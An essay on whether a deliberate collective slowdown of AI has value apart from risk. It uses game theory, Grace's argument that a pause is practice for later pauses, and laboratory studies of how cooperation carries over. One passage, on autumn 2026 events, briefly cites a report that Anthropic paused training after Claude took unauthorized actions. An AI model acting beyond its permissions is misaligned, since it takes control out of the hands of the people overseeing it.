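# Whether a deliberate collective slowdown of a technology has value apart from the technology's risks

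## What a collective slowdown is, and four ways its value could be independent of risk

A collective slowdown of a technology is a choice by several companies, laboratories or countries to develop or use it more slowly than they could. Governments and scientists have held back quite a few technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning, usually because they feared some harm or had an ethical objection. The current case is artificial intelligence (AI), which some of the people building it think could cause human extinction. In mid-2026, though, two supporters of an AI pause gave reasons that don't obviously depend on that risk. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) backed a pause "even if the danger isn't as existential" as the most worried people imagine, because it would let humanity prove that it can make choices about powerful technology.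 The researcher Katja Grace argued that one successful pause would make it much more likely that the world could pause again.

If either of them is right, a slowdown has some value apart from the technology's dangers. How much they are claiming depends on what "apart from" means, and people mean at least four things by it.

### Slowdowns, pauses and bans

"Slowdown" is the broadest term in use. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, included three things under it: reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. A slowdown is collective when several actors hold back by agreement or under a common rule. An unplanned fall in investment also slows the work, but it isn't a collective slowdown in this sense.

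A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined activity for a set time or until some condition holds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has called for both kinds. Its open letter of March 2023 asked for six months without training any AI system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly everything) until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the second demand as a moratorium. This seems right, despite the word "prohibition", because the prohibition would end once those conditions were met.

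A ban has no built-in end, but in practice the line between a ban and a moratorium is blurry. If a moratorium can be lifted only after a formal proof of safety, and nobody can produce one, it is effectively a ban. Regulators also lift bans. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s.

One actor can also slow down alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, distinguishes this individual restraint from the collective kind, in which several actors slow down because of some interaction with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator. In one form of individual restraint, a developer that is ahead of its rivals can "burn a lead" by using some of its head start for safety work while staying in front. In the other,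 it drops out of the race, slowing or stopping even though it will fall behind. Both have the advantage of not needing anyone else's consent. But a six-month lead gives a developer at most six months for safety work before its rivals catch up, and when one developer drops out, the others can keep building whatever worried it.

Collective restraint is supposed to solve that problem, and it can come about through law or a voluntary deal. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* points out that a law binds everyone in some large group, whereas a voluntary pause meant to reduce AI risk reaches only the organisations that already worry about that risk. This is one practical reason to ask whether a slowdown has value apart from reducing risk, since somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary might still join for another reason.

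### Four meanings of "independent of risk"

Most people who want a slowdown want it for instrumental reasons. They value it for something else that it brings about, such as fewer accidents or more time for research. A thing has value in itself if it would still be worth having without any of its effects, as many people think is true of friendship. Someone who says that a slowdown is worth something apart from the risks could have either kind of value in mind, and the instrumental claims also differ a lot in strength:

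1. The slowdown has value even if nobody can put a probability on catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement works this way. It sets a condition for going ahead, and the condition contains no number.
2. The slowdown has value even if there is no prospect of catastrophe, because the technology does ordinary harm or because people don't know what it will do. Sloan argues this too: language models are changing faster than anybody can make sense of them, so slow down and make sense of them.
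3. The slowdown has value even if this technology does no harm at all. Grace's point about pausing again would be an example, provided that pausing something harmless is good practice.
4. The slowdown has value even if nothing further comes of it. Somebody who thinks it simply good for a society to set its own pace together, whatever the results, believes this.

On the third claim, a slowdown could be valuable as practice even if the technology being slowed were safe, but only if some later technology will be dangerous enough to require a slowdown.

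Hardly anyone defends the fourth claim outright. Sloan (2026) came close in *The architecture of a pause*, writing that a slowdown would be evidence that our civilization has some wisdom. But evidence is mostly useful for what people learn from it, so this benefit is also instrumental. And a slowdown is evidence of wisdom only if slowing down is wise, which requires some other reason to do it.

Many disputes about pauses come from mixing up these claims. Suppose a supporter says you needn't believe in doom to want a pause, and a critic answers that it would be silly to delay a harmless technology. They may not disagree about anything. The supporter could be thinking of lost jobs and confused voters, while the critic has assumed the technology causes neither. People also mistake "I can't give you a probability" for "the probability is negligible", although a person who refuses to name a number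 may well think the danger is high.

Shifting between these claims matters because each needs its own support. Justifying a slowdown without estimating the probability of harm requires a defensible rule for deciding without probabilities. Justifying one without appealing to catastrophe requires showing that ordinary harms are large enough to outweigh the losses from delay. The claim that slowing even a harmless technology has value needs evidence that a slowdown changes what people can do later. Whether a slowdown has value in itself is an ethical question that experiments can't settle. Sloan can hold two of these views at once, but the fact that language models baffle people doesn't show that a pause would prove humanity's power to choose.

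### The certified-safe case

To keep the claims apart, it helps to imagine a technology that is harmless and that everyone knows is harmless. An inspector whom all sides trust has certified that it will cause neither ordinary harms nor catastrophes. What reason is left to slow it down?

If a technology is certified harmless, the 2025 statement gives little or no reason to slow it down, since scientists already agree that it is safe, although the statement's condition of public support would still apply. Sloan's wish to make sense of language models also stops being a reason, at least if the point of understanding them was to avoid harm. Two arguments remain: that a slowdown is useful practice, and that people should prove they can choose. But these benefits now have to justify the harm caused by waiting, which the certificate doesn't reduce. If the technology is a vaccine, for example, people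 will die during the delay.

An argument that fails this test can still be very good, but it depends on risk, as most of the familiar reasons for a moratorium do. The case is also artificial, since real technologies don't come with certificates of safety. Finding out whether a technology is safe takes time, and that can be a strong reason to go slowly, but the reason depends on uncertainty about safety and no longer applies once the technology is certified safe.

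### Why slowing down alone is hard

A collective slowdown requires several actors to stick to it, and game theory is the usual tool for analyzing whether they would. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND research institute in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal.

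In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out how this looks to people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The outcome is worth 3 to each country if both hold back and 2 to each if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 4 to that country and 0 to the other. So each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is more dangerous, and winning less valuable, than supporters of racing suppose.

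The alternative is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a rabbit alone. Each wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. This gives two stable outcomes, where neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Both hunters prefer the same outcome, but neither is assured that the other will cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development (2019)* observes that anything which solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, so the stag hunt is the easier problem. Neither game is specific to AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both to analyse how states decide whether to arm.

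A single probability can determine which game the players are in. Grace's 2022 essay imagines a race in which each builder gives up one unit of value and a lone builder takes ten from the other side, but building may also destroy ten units for each of them. With no chance of destruction, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 50% chance, building alone loses one unit on average, and each side does best to copy the other. Grace later used a more everyday analogy in TIME, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person thinks of sprinting because another, Bob, might sprint less carefully.

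### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries, one of them yours. You think that if you build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you shape the world order. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise your rival shapes the order. If neither of you rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between yours and theirs.

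Carlsmith doesn't say what happens if both sides rush or how much you dislike the rival's order, so working through the example requires some assumptions. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, the in-between order 0.5, and your own order 1. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, that the risk depends on who does, and that the rival's preferences mirror yours. The table shows what each outcome is then worth to you, with the danger removed in the last column.

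| | Rival's order worth 0.5 | Rival's order worth 0 | Rival's order worth 0.5, no extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| You rush alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Rival rushes alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first column is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, you get 0.675 by holding back too and 0.50 by rushing, so you hold back without a treaty forcing you to. If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing (0.35 against 0.20). The second column uses the same probabilities but assumes you regard the rival's order as no better than extinction. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better even against a restrained rival (0.50 against 0.45). The game changes from one to the other when you value the rival's order at about a ninth of your own. So the example supports mutual restraint unless the players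 consider losing almost as bad as everyone dying, as some leaders may.

How bad it is to lose matters here because somebody's order still prevails after both sides go slowly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, instead assumes that a pause means nobody builds, so how bad losing is doesn't affect whether a mutual pause is stable. Under that assumption, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause becomes stable once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

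Restraint can also be more robust than in the first column. Carlsmith mentions that two rushed projects might add to each other's risk. Suppose both projects get built and fail independently, and either failure is fatal. The chance of surviving a mutual rush is then 0.5 times 0.4, or 20%, and since survival leads to an in-between order, the rush is worth 0.15. Holding back while the rival rushes is worth 0.20, so holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

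In an ordinary stag hunt, a player does better to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the first column, it needs to think this at least 46% likely. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the confidence required is always short of certainty and falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so imperfect methods for checking compliance can still be good enough. The marchers whom Sloan joined wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. A lab would benefit from keeping that promise in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would want to break it as soon as the others had stopped.

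Real players may not fit either game. Carlsmith notes that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and may not even prefer everyone slowing down. Players may also be unequal. Roussel and colleagues model a race between two states, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and find conditions under which the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

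All of this relies on danger to hold the slowdown together. The last column of the table is the certified-safe case, and there both holding back and both rushing are worth 0.75, while a lone rusher gets 1. Nobody gains from slowing down together, and everybody has a reason to cheat. The model in Abraham and colleagues behaves in the same way. Mutual restraint is stable in it when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B),

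where c is the shared cost of a rushed technology, A and B are the payoffs from getting there first and second, and x is the chance that a country which holds back against a racing rival gets there first anyway. If c is zero, the condition fails for any first-mover advantage at all. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, two players who always choose the unsafe option actually do better than two who always choose the safe one, until the accumulated risk passes about 13%.

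These models leave out any benefit from practice or from showing that a slowdown is possible, so an argument for slowing down even a technology certified as safe has to add one. Let v be a benefit that each side gets only if both slow down. In Abraham and colleagues' condition, v is added to c on the left-hand side. In the last column of the table, the slowdown could hold without enforcement only if v exceeded 0.25, a quarter of the value of winning outright. With enforcement, a smaller v would be enough, as long as it exceeded the loss from the delay. If a technology carries some danger, even a modest v lowers the level of danger at which a collective slowdown becomes stable.

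## Slowing down as practice for a later slowdown

Practice is the obvious candidate for v. In June 2026 Grace published a short case for pausing AI as soon as possible, aimed at people who want a pause eventually but not yet. Some of them want to wait until AI is good enough to help with safety research, and others say that today's models aren't dangerous. Grace replied that some models seem somewhat dangerous, and that nobody can tell how dangerous new ones are. She also argued that a pause now would greatly raise the chance of another one later, because doing something once usually helps a lot with doing it again, and that a pause may be too important to attempt for the first time in an emergency.

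Grace didn't lay this out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The world will probably need to slow down a dangerous technology at some later date.
2. First attempts at slowing down are slow and clumsy.
3. Some of what people gain from a first attempt carries over to the next one: the machinery (laws, inspectors, ways of checking compliance), the skill in using it, and the belief that slowing down is possible.
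4. The practice costs less than it gains.

Grace thinks a major reason people don't support a pause is that it looks impossible to them. In her view, the public mostly hates AI but feels powerless because it has accepted the idea that nobody can stop technological progress. She thinks more people would push for a pause if they saw institutions stop something.

### What practice is worth

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

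value of practice = q × (change in success chance) × B − c

Here q is the chance that a slowdown is needed later, B is the loss that the later slowdown would avert if it succeeded, and c is the loss from the practice itself. The change in success chance is how much more likely the later slowdown is to succeed because of the earlier one.

Suppose q is 0.2, B is 100 units, and practice raises the chance of success from 10% to 15%. Then practice is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1 unit before costs. If the first slowdown instead goes badly and the backlash cuts the chance from 10% to 8%, practice is worth −0.2 × 0.02 × 100 = −0.4 units before costs.

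These numbers are invented, but two conclusions hold without them. Whether practice helps or hurts depends entirely on how it changes the chance of success, which nobody has measured for pauses. The gain is also a small fraction of B, because the formula multiplies B by two numbers well below one. In the good case above, practice is worthwhile only if its downsides amount to less than 1% of the loss at stake.

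That is a problem if the value of practice is supposed to keep countries from cheating on a slowdown. In Carlsmith's example with the danger removed, neither country would cheat if v exceeded a quarter of the value of winning outright. With the numbers above, v is 1% of B, so B would have to be more than 25 times the value of winning. Somebody who counts extinction as the loss of all future generations might well accept that B is that large. A leader who thinks extinction is about as bad as winning is good would not accept it, and so would cheat. For most players, then, a slowdown that offers only practice needs enforcement.

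### Practising on something harmless

A practice slowdown could be worthwhile even if the technology is certified safe, because none of the terms in the formula depends on the technology doing harm. If the technology is somewhat dangerous, slowing it also reduces that danger, which offsets some or all of the losses from slowing down. Grace's proposal is an example, since she thinks AI is already somewhat dangerous.

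However, q and B depend on risk from a later version of the technology or from a different one. If no such danger is coming, q is zero and the practice is a pure loss. So the argument is independent of risk only in the third sense, that it doesn't require harm from *this* technology.

The argument for practice also depends somewhat on estimates of probability. If practice yields a gain of five percentage points, it is worthwhile only if q × B is more than 20 times c. A supporter doesn't need to name a value for q, but has to believe that the future danger is large compared with the losses from a practice slowdown.

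Practice also carries over best between similar technologies, which makes the argument less independent of the technology's own risks. Inspectors who have learned to count AI chips in data centres will be most useful for slowing a later generation of AI, and much less useful for slowing research on engineered viruses, which doesn't need such chips. So the practice argument for pausing AI works best for people who already expect later AI to be dangerous. Somebody who thinks AI will always be safe but worries about biology could accept the argument in principle, but would have to believe that much more general things carry over, such as diplomatic habits or public confidence.

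If practice is the only purpose of a slowdown, people should practise on a technology whose delay would do the least harm. Practice is no reason to delay a life-saving vaccine when slowing something trivial would teach the same lessons.

### How clumsy a first attempt would be

Some of Grace's readers doubted that a first pause would be slow to arrange. One pointed to the US government's recent controls on new AI models and argued that after a frightening incident, the government could get most of the way to a pause by telling the big American labs to stop and working out the details later. But another reader expected it to take years. Somebody would have to build support and write proposals, and countries would negotiate, fail, negotiate again, and then agree to start two years later.

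Both could be right, because they have different pauses in mind. A government can quickly order a handful of domestic companies to pause. Agreeing on terms with a rival country and checking that it complies takes much longer, as the more optimistic reader conceded in the case of China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers how the world might halt dangerous AI development, similarly puts a short-term pause first, because the infrastructure for a halt lasting years or decades won't be ready immediately.

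*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) also supports the first two premises, although Leicht dislikes pauses. He calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, but he expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development fairly soon, either because progress itself alarms them or because harmful incidents keep happening. He also thinks nobody knows what this "pacing" would consist of, and that policymakers' first attempt will be flawed unless someone designs a better version beforehand. But his remedy is to do that design work now, which doesn't require anyone to pause development.

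If the international part of a slowdown is the clumsy part, the practice has to include it. A purely American pause would mostly rehearse what the American government can already do, though it might produce something useful, such as a workable definition of a pause. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a single company can define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Other companies and countries could then adapt and strengthen that definition. This seems plausible for questions like which training runs count, but a company that stops on its own terms learns much less about how to verify that a hostile government has stopped.

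### Pausing credit

Another objection is that pauses are useful, so nobody should waste one. Grace calls the assumption behind it "pausing credit": people can pause for only a limited total time, perhaps a few months, and any time they use now won't be available later. If so, the change in success chance in the formula is negative.

The idea is older than Grace's name for it. *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten that surveys the pause debate, describes a "surgical pause" just before somebody would build dangerous AI. Safety researchers get more done when they have more advanced systems to experiment on, so a six-month pause then would help them more than one now. The pause has to be short because a long one would give rivals such as China time to catch up.

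One of Grace's readers said that people who reason like this usually have in mind the pausing developer's lead over those who keep going. That lead is limited. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader who is six months ahead and finds that it can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. The pause can outlast the lead because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. But the 12-month figure largely reflects the model's parameters, which are set to give the follower a catch-up time of 12 months. The more robust point is that a leader who uses half of its lead on a practice pause has less left for the real one.

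This is a good objection to pausing alone, but it is much weaker against a collective slowdown, because the gap stays roughly the same if the follower stops too. The same reader made this point, and didn't know of anyone who thinks an international pause is feasible but could last only a few months.

A collective slowdown could still use up a different kind of credit, people's patience. Voters and investors might put up with one expensive delay but not two. It isn't clear whether a delay uses up patience or builds it. Grace more or less assumes that it builds patience, while those who believe in credit assume that it uses patience up. Neither side offers much evidence.

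Models of the best time to pause don't settle this either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the best time to start a single pause is at an intermediate point, 9.2 months in, and a pause then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. If developers also have to keep the risk below a fixed ceiling throughout, the best start is 13.5 months in and the cut is 43.2 points. These results support waiting a while before pausing. But because the model includes only one pause, it can't show any effect of a first pause on a second, which is what Grace and her critics disagree about.

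### Pausing before it gets harder

Waiting also has a cost if pauses get harder over time. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, added this to Grace's case in July. By human-level AI he means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, and he gives several reasons why stopping at that point would be difficult:

- Human-level AI would be worth a great deal of money, so companies and their lobbyists would fight harder to keep going.
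- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI, probably by more, because capabilities are easier to measure. If someone in a garage can then do what used to take a team of PhDs, secret research becomes much harder to catch.
- A company that plans to stop at the last minute will have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain disaster. Dickens doesn't expect it to judge the risk rationally under that pressure.
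- By then AI may have changed society so much that plans made today no longer work.

On the other side, Dickens says that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may turn against it strongly enough to outweigh the money, and he hopes the backlash will be that strong. He also notes that politicians may take so long to agree that slowing down "as soon as possible" turns out to mean slowing down at human level anyway.

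The argument about money seems the strongest of these, and it doesn't depend on danger, since a harmless technology also gets harder to stop as more people earn a living from it. But Dickens's argument concerns when to pause, and it would favour an early pause even if nobody learned anything from it. It both strengthens and weakens Grace's argument. Practising now means giving up less, which lowers c, but the more a human-level pause differs from an early one, the less the early one prepares anyone for it. Persuading companies to delay a product that loses money is poor training for persuading them to give up one that earns trillions. Early practice would help most with things that stay the same, like the method for checking what a data centre is doing, and least with resisting lobbyists.

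### What the practice costs

Grace's June post said little about the downsides of slowing down. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), written in November, addresses the worry about excessive regulation. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that most badly designed regulation would just slow AI down more than intended. She also thinks it unlikely that the world would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

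This is a reasonable reply if AI is dangerous, but it doesn't help in the certified-safe case. Everything lost to the delay then counts against the practice, and so does any chance that the delay becomes permanent. One of Grace's readers thought that chance was high, arguing that a regulator that exists to prevent a technology has no incentive to allow it, and gave nuclear power as an example.

Even a small chance of never restarting the technology would matter. Suppose the harmless technology is worth 100 units, as much as the loss that a later slowdown might avert. A 1% chance of never restarting it is then an expected loss of 1 unit, which cancels the entire gain from practice in the good case above. Grace needs the chance only to be "low", since she is weighing permanent delay against extinction. For a slowdown done purely as practice, the chance would have to be very low, which is a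 reason to give any such slowdown a fixed end date.

### Belief in danger and belief in feasibility

One reader raised another objection to Grace's emphasis on feasibility. The reader thought that the main obstacle to a pause is that few people expect AI to be powerful enough to be dangerous soon, and that this obstacle is weakening rapidly. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a moratorium starts to serve a state's own interest once the state thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough. They also observe that concern about superintelligence went from the fringe to mainstream politics in under three years without a practice pause.

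If that reader is right, showing that a pause is possible won't achieve much by itself, but practice may still be useful. Suppose a later slowdown succeeds only if enough leaders want it and they then manage to carry it out. With a 20% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, it succeeds 10% of the time. Practice that raises the 50% to 75% raises the chance of success to 15%, as in the example above. Now suppose AI becomes so frightening that the chance of leaders wanting a slowdown is 80%. The same improvement in competence then raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, so practice is worth 4 units instead of 1. Knowing how to slow down therefore matters more as more people come to believe in the danger. The reader mostly agreed that machinery for pausing would help, even if nobody used it.

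Events in the autumn of 2026 provide a small test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet before going back. OpenAI also paused some training. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. One popular commentator wished the companies would act proactively next time.

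On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended).

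The first pause followed an incident, and a second came within three months without one. This is what we would expect if Grace is right, but it is weak evidence, because the same worries could have produced both pauses and Amodei had already signed the letter. In both cases, one company was restraining itself, and a delay of about six weeks is short compared with what some people think is needed. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

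Two pauses inside one company don't seem to have convinced its chief executive, Amodei, that a general pause is feasible. In the same essay that announced the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A successful international pause might change his mind about "infeasible", but not necessarily about "undesirable", since his reasons include AI's great benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. Lifland and his colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar concern about authoritarian states. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

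### What people would learn from a real pause

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a pause. One of Grace's readers was about 50-50 on whether pausing early makes a later pause more or less likely. If the immediate risk is low, a pause by one country might only let China catch up. Powerful interests could then point out, probably correctly, that the pause hadn't made anyone much safer, and people would remember that the next time a pause was proposed.

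Practice can be worthwhile even if it is as likely to backfire as to work, because the size of each effect also matters. If practice gains 1 unit when it works and loses 0.4 when it backfires, even odds make it worth 0.3 units on average, and it breaks even at about a 29% chance of working. If practice also loses half a unit whether or not it works, it needs about a 64% chance of working to break even.

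The danger of backfiring is probably greatest in the certified-safe case. If governments halt a harmless technology as though it were dangerous, they will look foolish, like someone who sets off a false fire alarm. They could avoid this by calling the slowdown a drill, since people who know an alarm is only a drill have no reason to distrust the next one. But voters seem unlikely to agree to a drill that costs billions, so a slowdown openly presented as practice would have to be small or short.

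Another reader doubted that a real pause would work as a trial run, because you control very little in a real pause and a trial requires keeping most things fixed while you watch what happens. The reader compared it to Covid, which they thought may have taught scientists a lot but made the public less willing to accept such measures again.

The objection is right about only some of the lessons. If a pause ends without a disaster, nobody can tell whether it prevented one or none was coming. Nor can anyone be sure that a rival who seemed to comply really did. So a single pause is a bad way to find out whether pausing reduces risk. But it would show how long it takes to write a definition that companies can follow, whether inspectors get into the buildings, and whether they notice a planted violation. Practice is most likely to help with these parts of a slowdown, and participants could agree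 beforehand on what would count as success. Researchers can separately study, in a laboratory, whether people who have cooperated once become more willing to cooperate in a new situation.

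## Experiments on whether cooperation carries over to new situations

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on moratoria, but economists have tested in the laboratory whether groups that have cooperated once find it easier to cooperate again. They have small groups play a game for money, then change the game, the stakes or the players, and see whether the earlier cooperation makes a difference. It often does, at least at first, but the size of the effect depends a lot on whether people keep the same partners and whether the new game looks like the old one.

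### When cheating starts to pay

The most encouraging result comes from Camerer and Knez (2000), *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*. Pairs of students played five rounds of a "weak-link" game, which is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Both players' earnings rise with the lower of the two numbers, but a player who picks above it loses some money. Both do best if they pick 7, and then neither has a reason to change. The same pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, also with the numbers 1 to 7. Two 7s paid $2.10 each and two 1s paid $1.50 each, but a player who chose 1 against a 7 got $2.70 and left the other with $0.90.

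All 12 pairs learned to choose 7 in the weak-link game. When the prisoner's dilemma began, 17 of the 24 players (71%) chose 7 again. In a comparison group whose pairs played the prisoner's dilemma twice instead, 15% of players chose 7 at the start of the first game and 30% at the start of the second. The difference is much bigger than researchers usually get by changing the payoffs or the wording.

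Camerer and Knez think that success in the first game set a precedent, meaning a shared expectation about what each player would do next. The players' guesses support this, since 20 of the 24 predicted that their partner would choose 7. (At least three of them expected full cooperation and didn't return it.)

But the effect faded, and by the fifth round only 38% still chose 7, against 10% in the comparison group. It also depended on the labels. Another 22 students played the same weak-link game, followed by a prisoner's dilemma with three choices, numbered 1 to 3, which paid the same as 1, 4 and 7 had. Half of them began with the most cooperative choice, which wasn't statistically different from the 42% of people who did so when starting their second dilemma. By the last round, the students with the successful history were cooperating less than the others, 18% against 38%. So most of the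 benefit seems to have come from "7" still meaning "cooperate". If slowdowns are similar, a second pause would gain most from the first by keeping the same definitions and thresholds.

Myung (2009), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, also found that groups that coordinated better in a weak-link game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma. Camerer and Knez cite another experiment, by T. K. Ahn and colleagues, in which people who had seen eight successful stag hunts cooperated 65% of the time afterwards, compared with 16% for people who had seen none. That gap probably overstates the effect of experience, because cooperative people are more likely to have successful stag hunts. Camerer and Knez's main comparison avoids this problem because it groups people by which game they played first, regardless of how well they did in it.

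Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, got nearly the opposite result. They put 140 students into groups of ten and randomly re-paired them every round. In both games, students chose between X and Y. They earned 20 cents each if both chose X, 10 cents each if both chose Y, and nothing for choosing X against a Y. Only the reward for choosing Y against an X changed. At 10 or 15 cents the game was a stag hunt, and at 25 or 30 cents it was a prisoner's dilemma. Each group played roughly 30 rounds of one game, 30 of the other, and then more of the first.

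Groups often learned to choose X in the stag hunt, but this never carried over to the prisoner's dilemma, even when the reward for cheating rose only from 15 to 25 cents. Players responded to the new payoffs, although the labels hadn't changed. Cooperation could in theory have survived, because each series of rounds had no fixed end and players could punish defection by defecting later.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Duffy and Fehr's students saw both sets of payoffs beforehand, and the computer showed the two sets in different colours. The most obvious difference is that Camerer and Knez kept the pairs together, so their students could learn what one particular partner would do, while Duffy and Fehr's students met somebody at random from a group of ten. If this explains the results, it is fairly good news for slowdowns, which involve a few governments and companies that know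 who they are dealing with. But the reward for cheating on an AI pause could rise by far more than ten cents as the technology becomes more lucrative. This was Dickens's worry about pausing at human level.

### Practising the harder game first

In Camerer and Knez's experiment, people practised on the easier game. A slowdown done purely for practice could have people practise on the harder one, and they might well fail at it. Slowing a certified-safe technology is a prisoner's dilemma, while the later slowdown of a dangerous one might be a stag hunt, in which cooperation is easier.

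Failure in a harder game doesn't usually prevent cooperation in an easier one. Duffy and Fehr ran their games in both orders, and groups that defected in the prisoner's dilemma mostly went on to cooperate in the stag hunt. *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games* (Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta, 2011) found something similar with two coordination games. In the harder one, payoffs depended on the lowest effort in the group, so one slacker could reduce everyone's payoff. In the easier one, they depended on the median effort, which a single slacker can't pull down. Failure in the harder game had no effect on the easier one, while success in the easier game raised effort in the harder one, though less so when the group's members changed.

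One of Grace's readers worried that a botched early pause would make later ones less likely. Duffy and Fehr's conclusion that people respond mainly to the payoffs in front of them is some reassurance on this point. It doesn't help Grace's case much, however, because it implies that a successful practice pause would also have little effect on later ones.

### Starting small

A group could also start with a small version of the same task and build up, rather than practise on something else. A 2010 laboratory experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested this with 256 people, most of them students. They played in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a set stake to a common pool. If all four contributed, each got the stake back plus the same amount again. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stake.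 This is a four-player stag hunt, so nobody could gain by letting the others contribute without them.

The experimenters randomly assigned 18 groups to each of three patterns of stakes. From round 7 on, all groups faced the same high stake, usually 14 points.

| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Groups where all four paid in round 7 | In round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 points throughout, then a jump | 33.3% | 33.3% |
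| Rising by 2 points a round, from 2 to 12 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Starting small wasn't enough by itself. About 70% of the groups that began with a constant low stake were succeeding before the jump, but only a third were succeeding after it. The share of individuals who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a group of four failed if even one member didn't pay. After a failed round, fewer than 20% of groups succeeded in the next one, and often none did. The players were told only whether everyone had paid, so they couldn't tell when just one member had held out.

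The experimenters then reshuffled everyone into new groups, still at the high stake. People whose stake had been raised gradually were more likely to pay in the first round (86.1%, against 73.9% for everyone else). If all four members of a group were 86% likely to pay, independently of each other, the group would succeed about 55% of the time, compared with 30% if they were all 74% likely. But the new groups mixed both kinds of people, many of the groups failed, and the difference disappeared by the second round. The people who had started gradually brought some optimism about strangers into their new groups, but lost it once the strangers failed to pay.

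For AI, this suggests starting with a short pause that has little at stake, then lengthening it with the same participants. The first pause might last six weeks, the next three months, and the third a year. But governments don't fully control the stakes. If AI suddenly becomes far more valuable, the next pause will be like the jump from 2 points to 14, however carefully they planned the steps.

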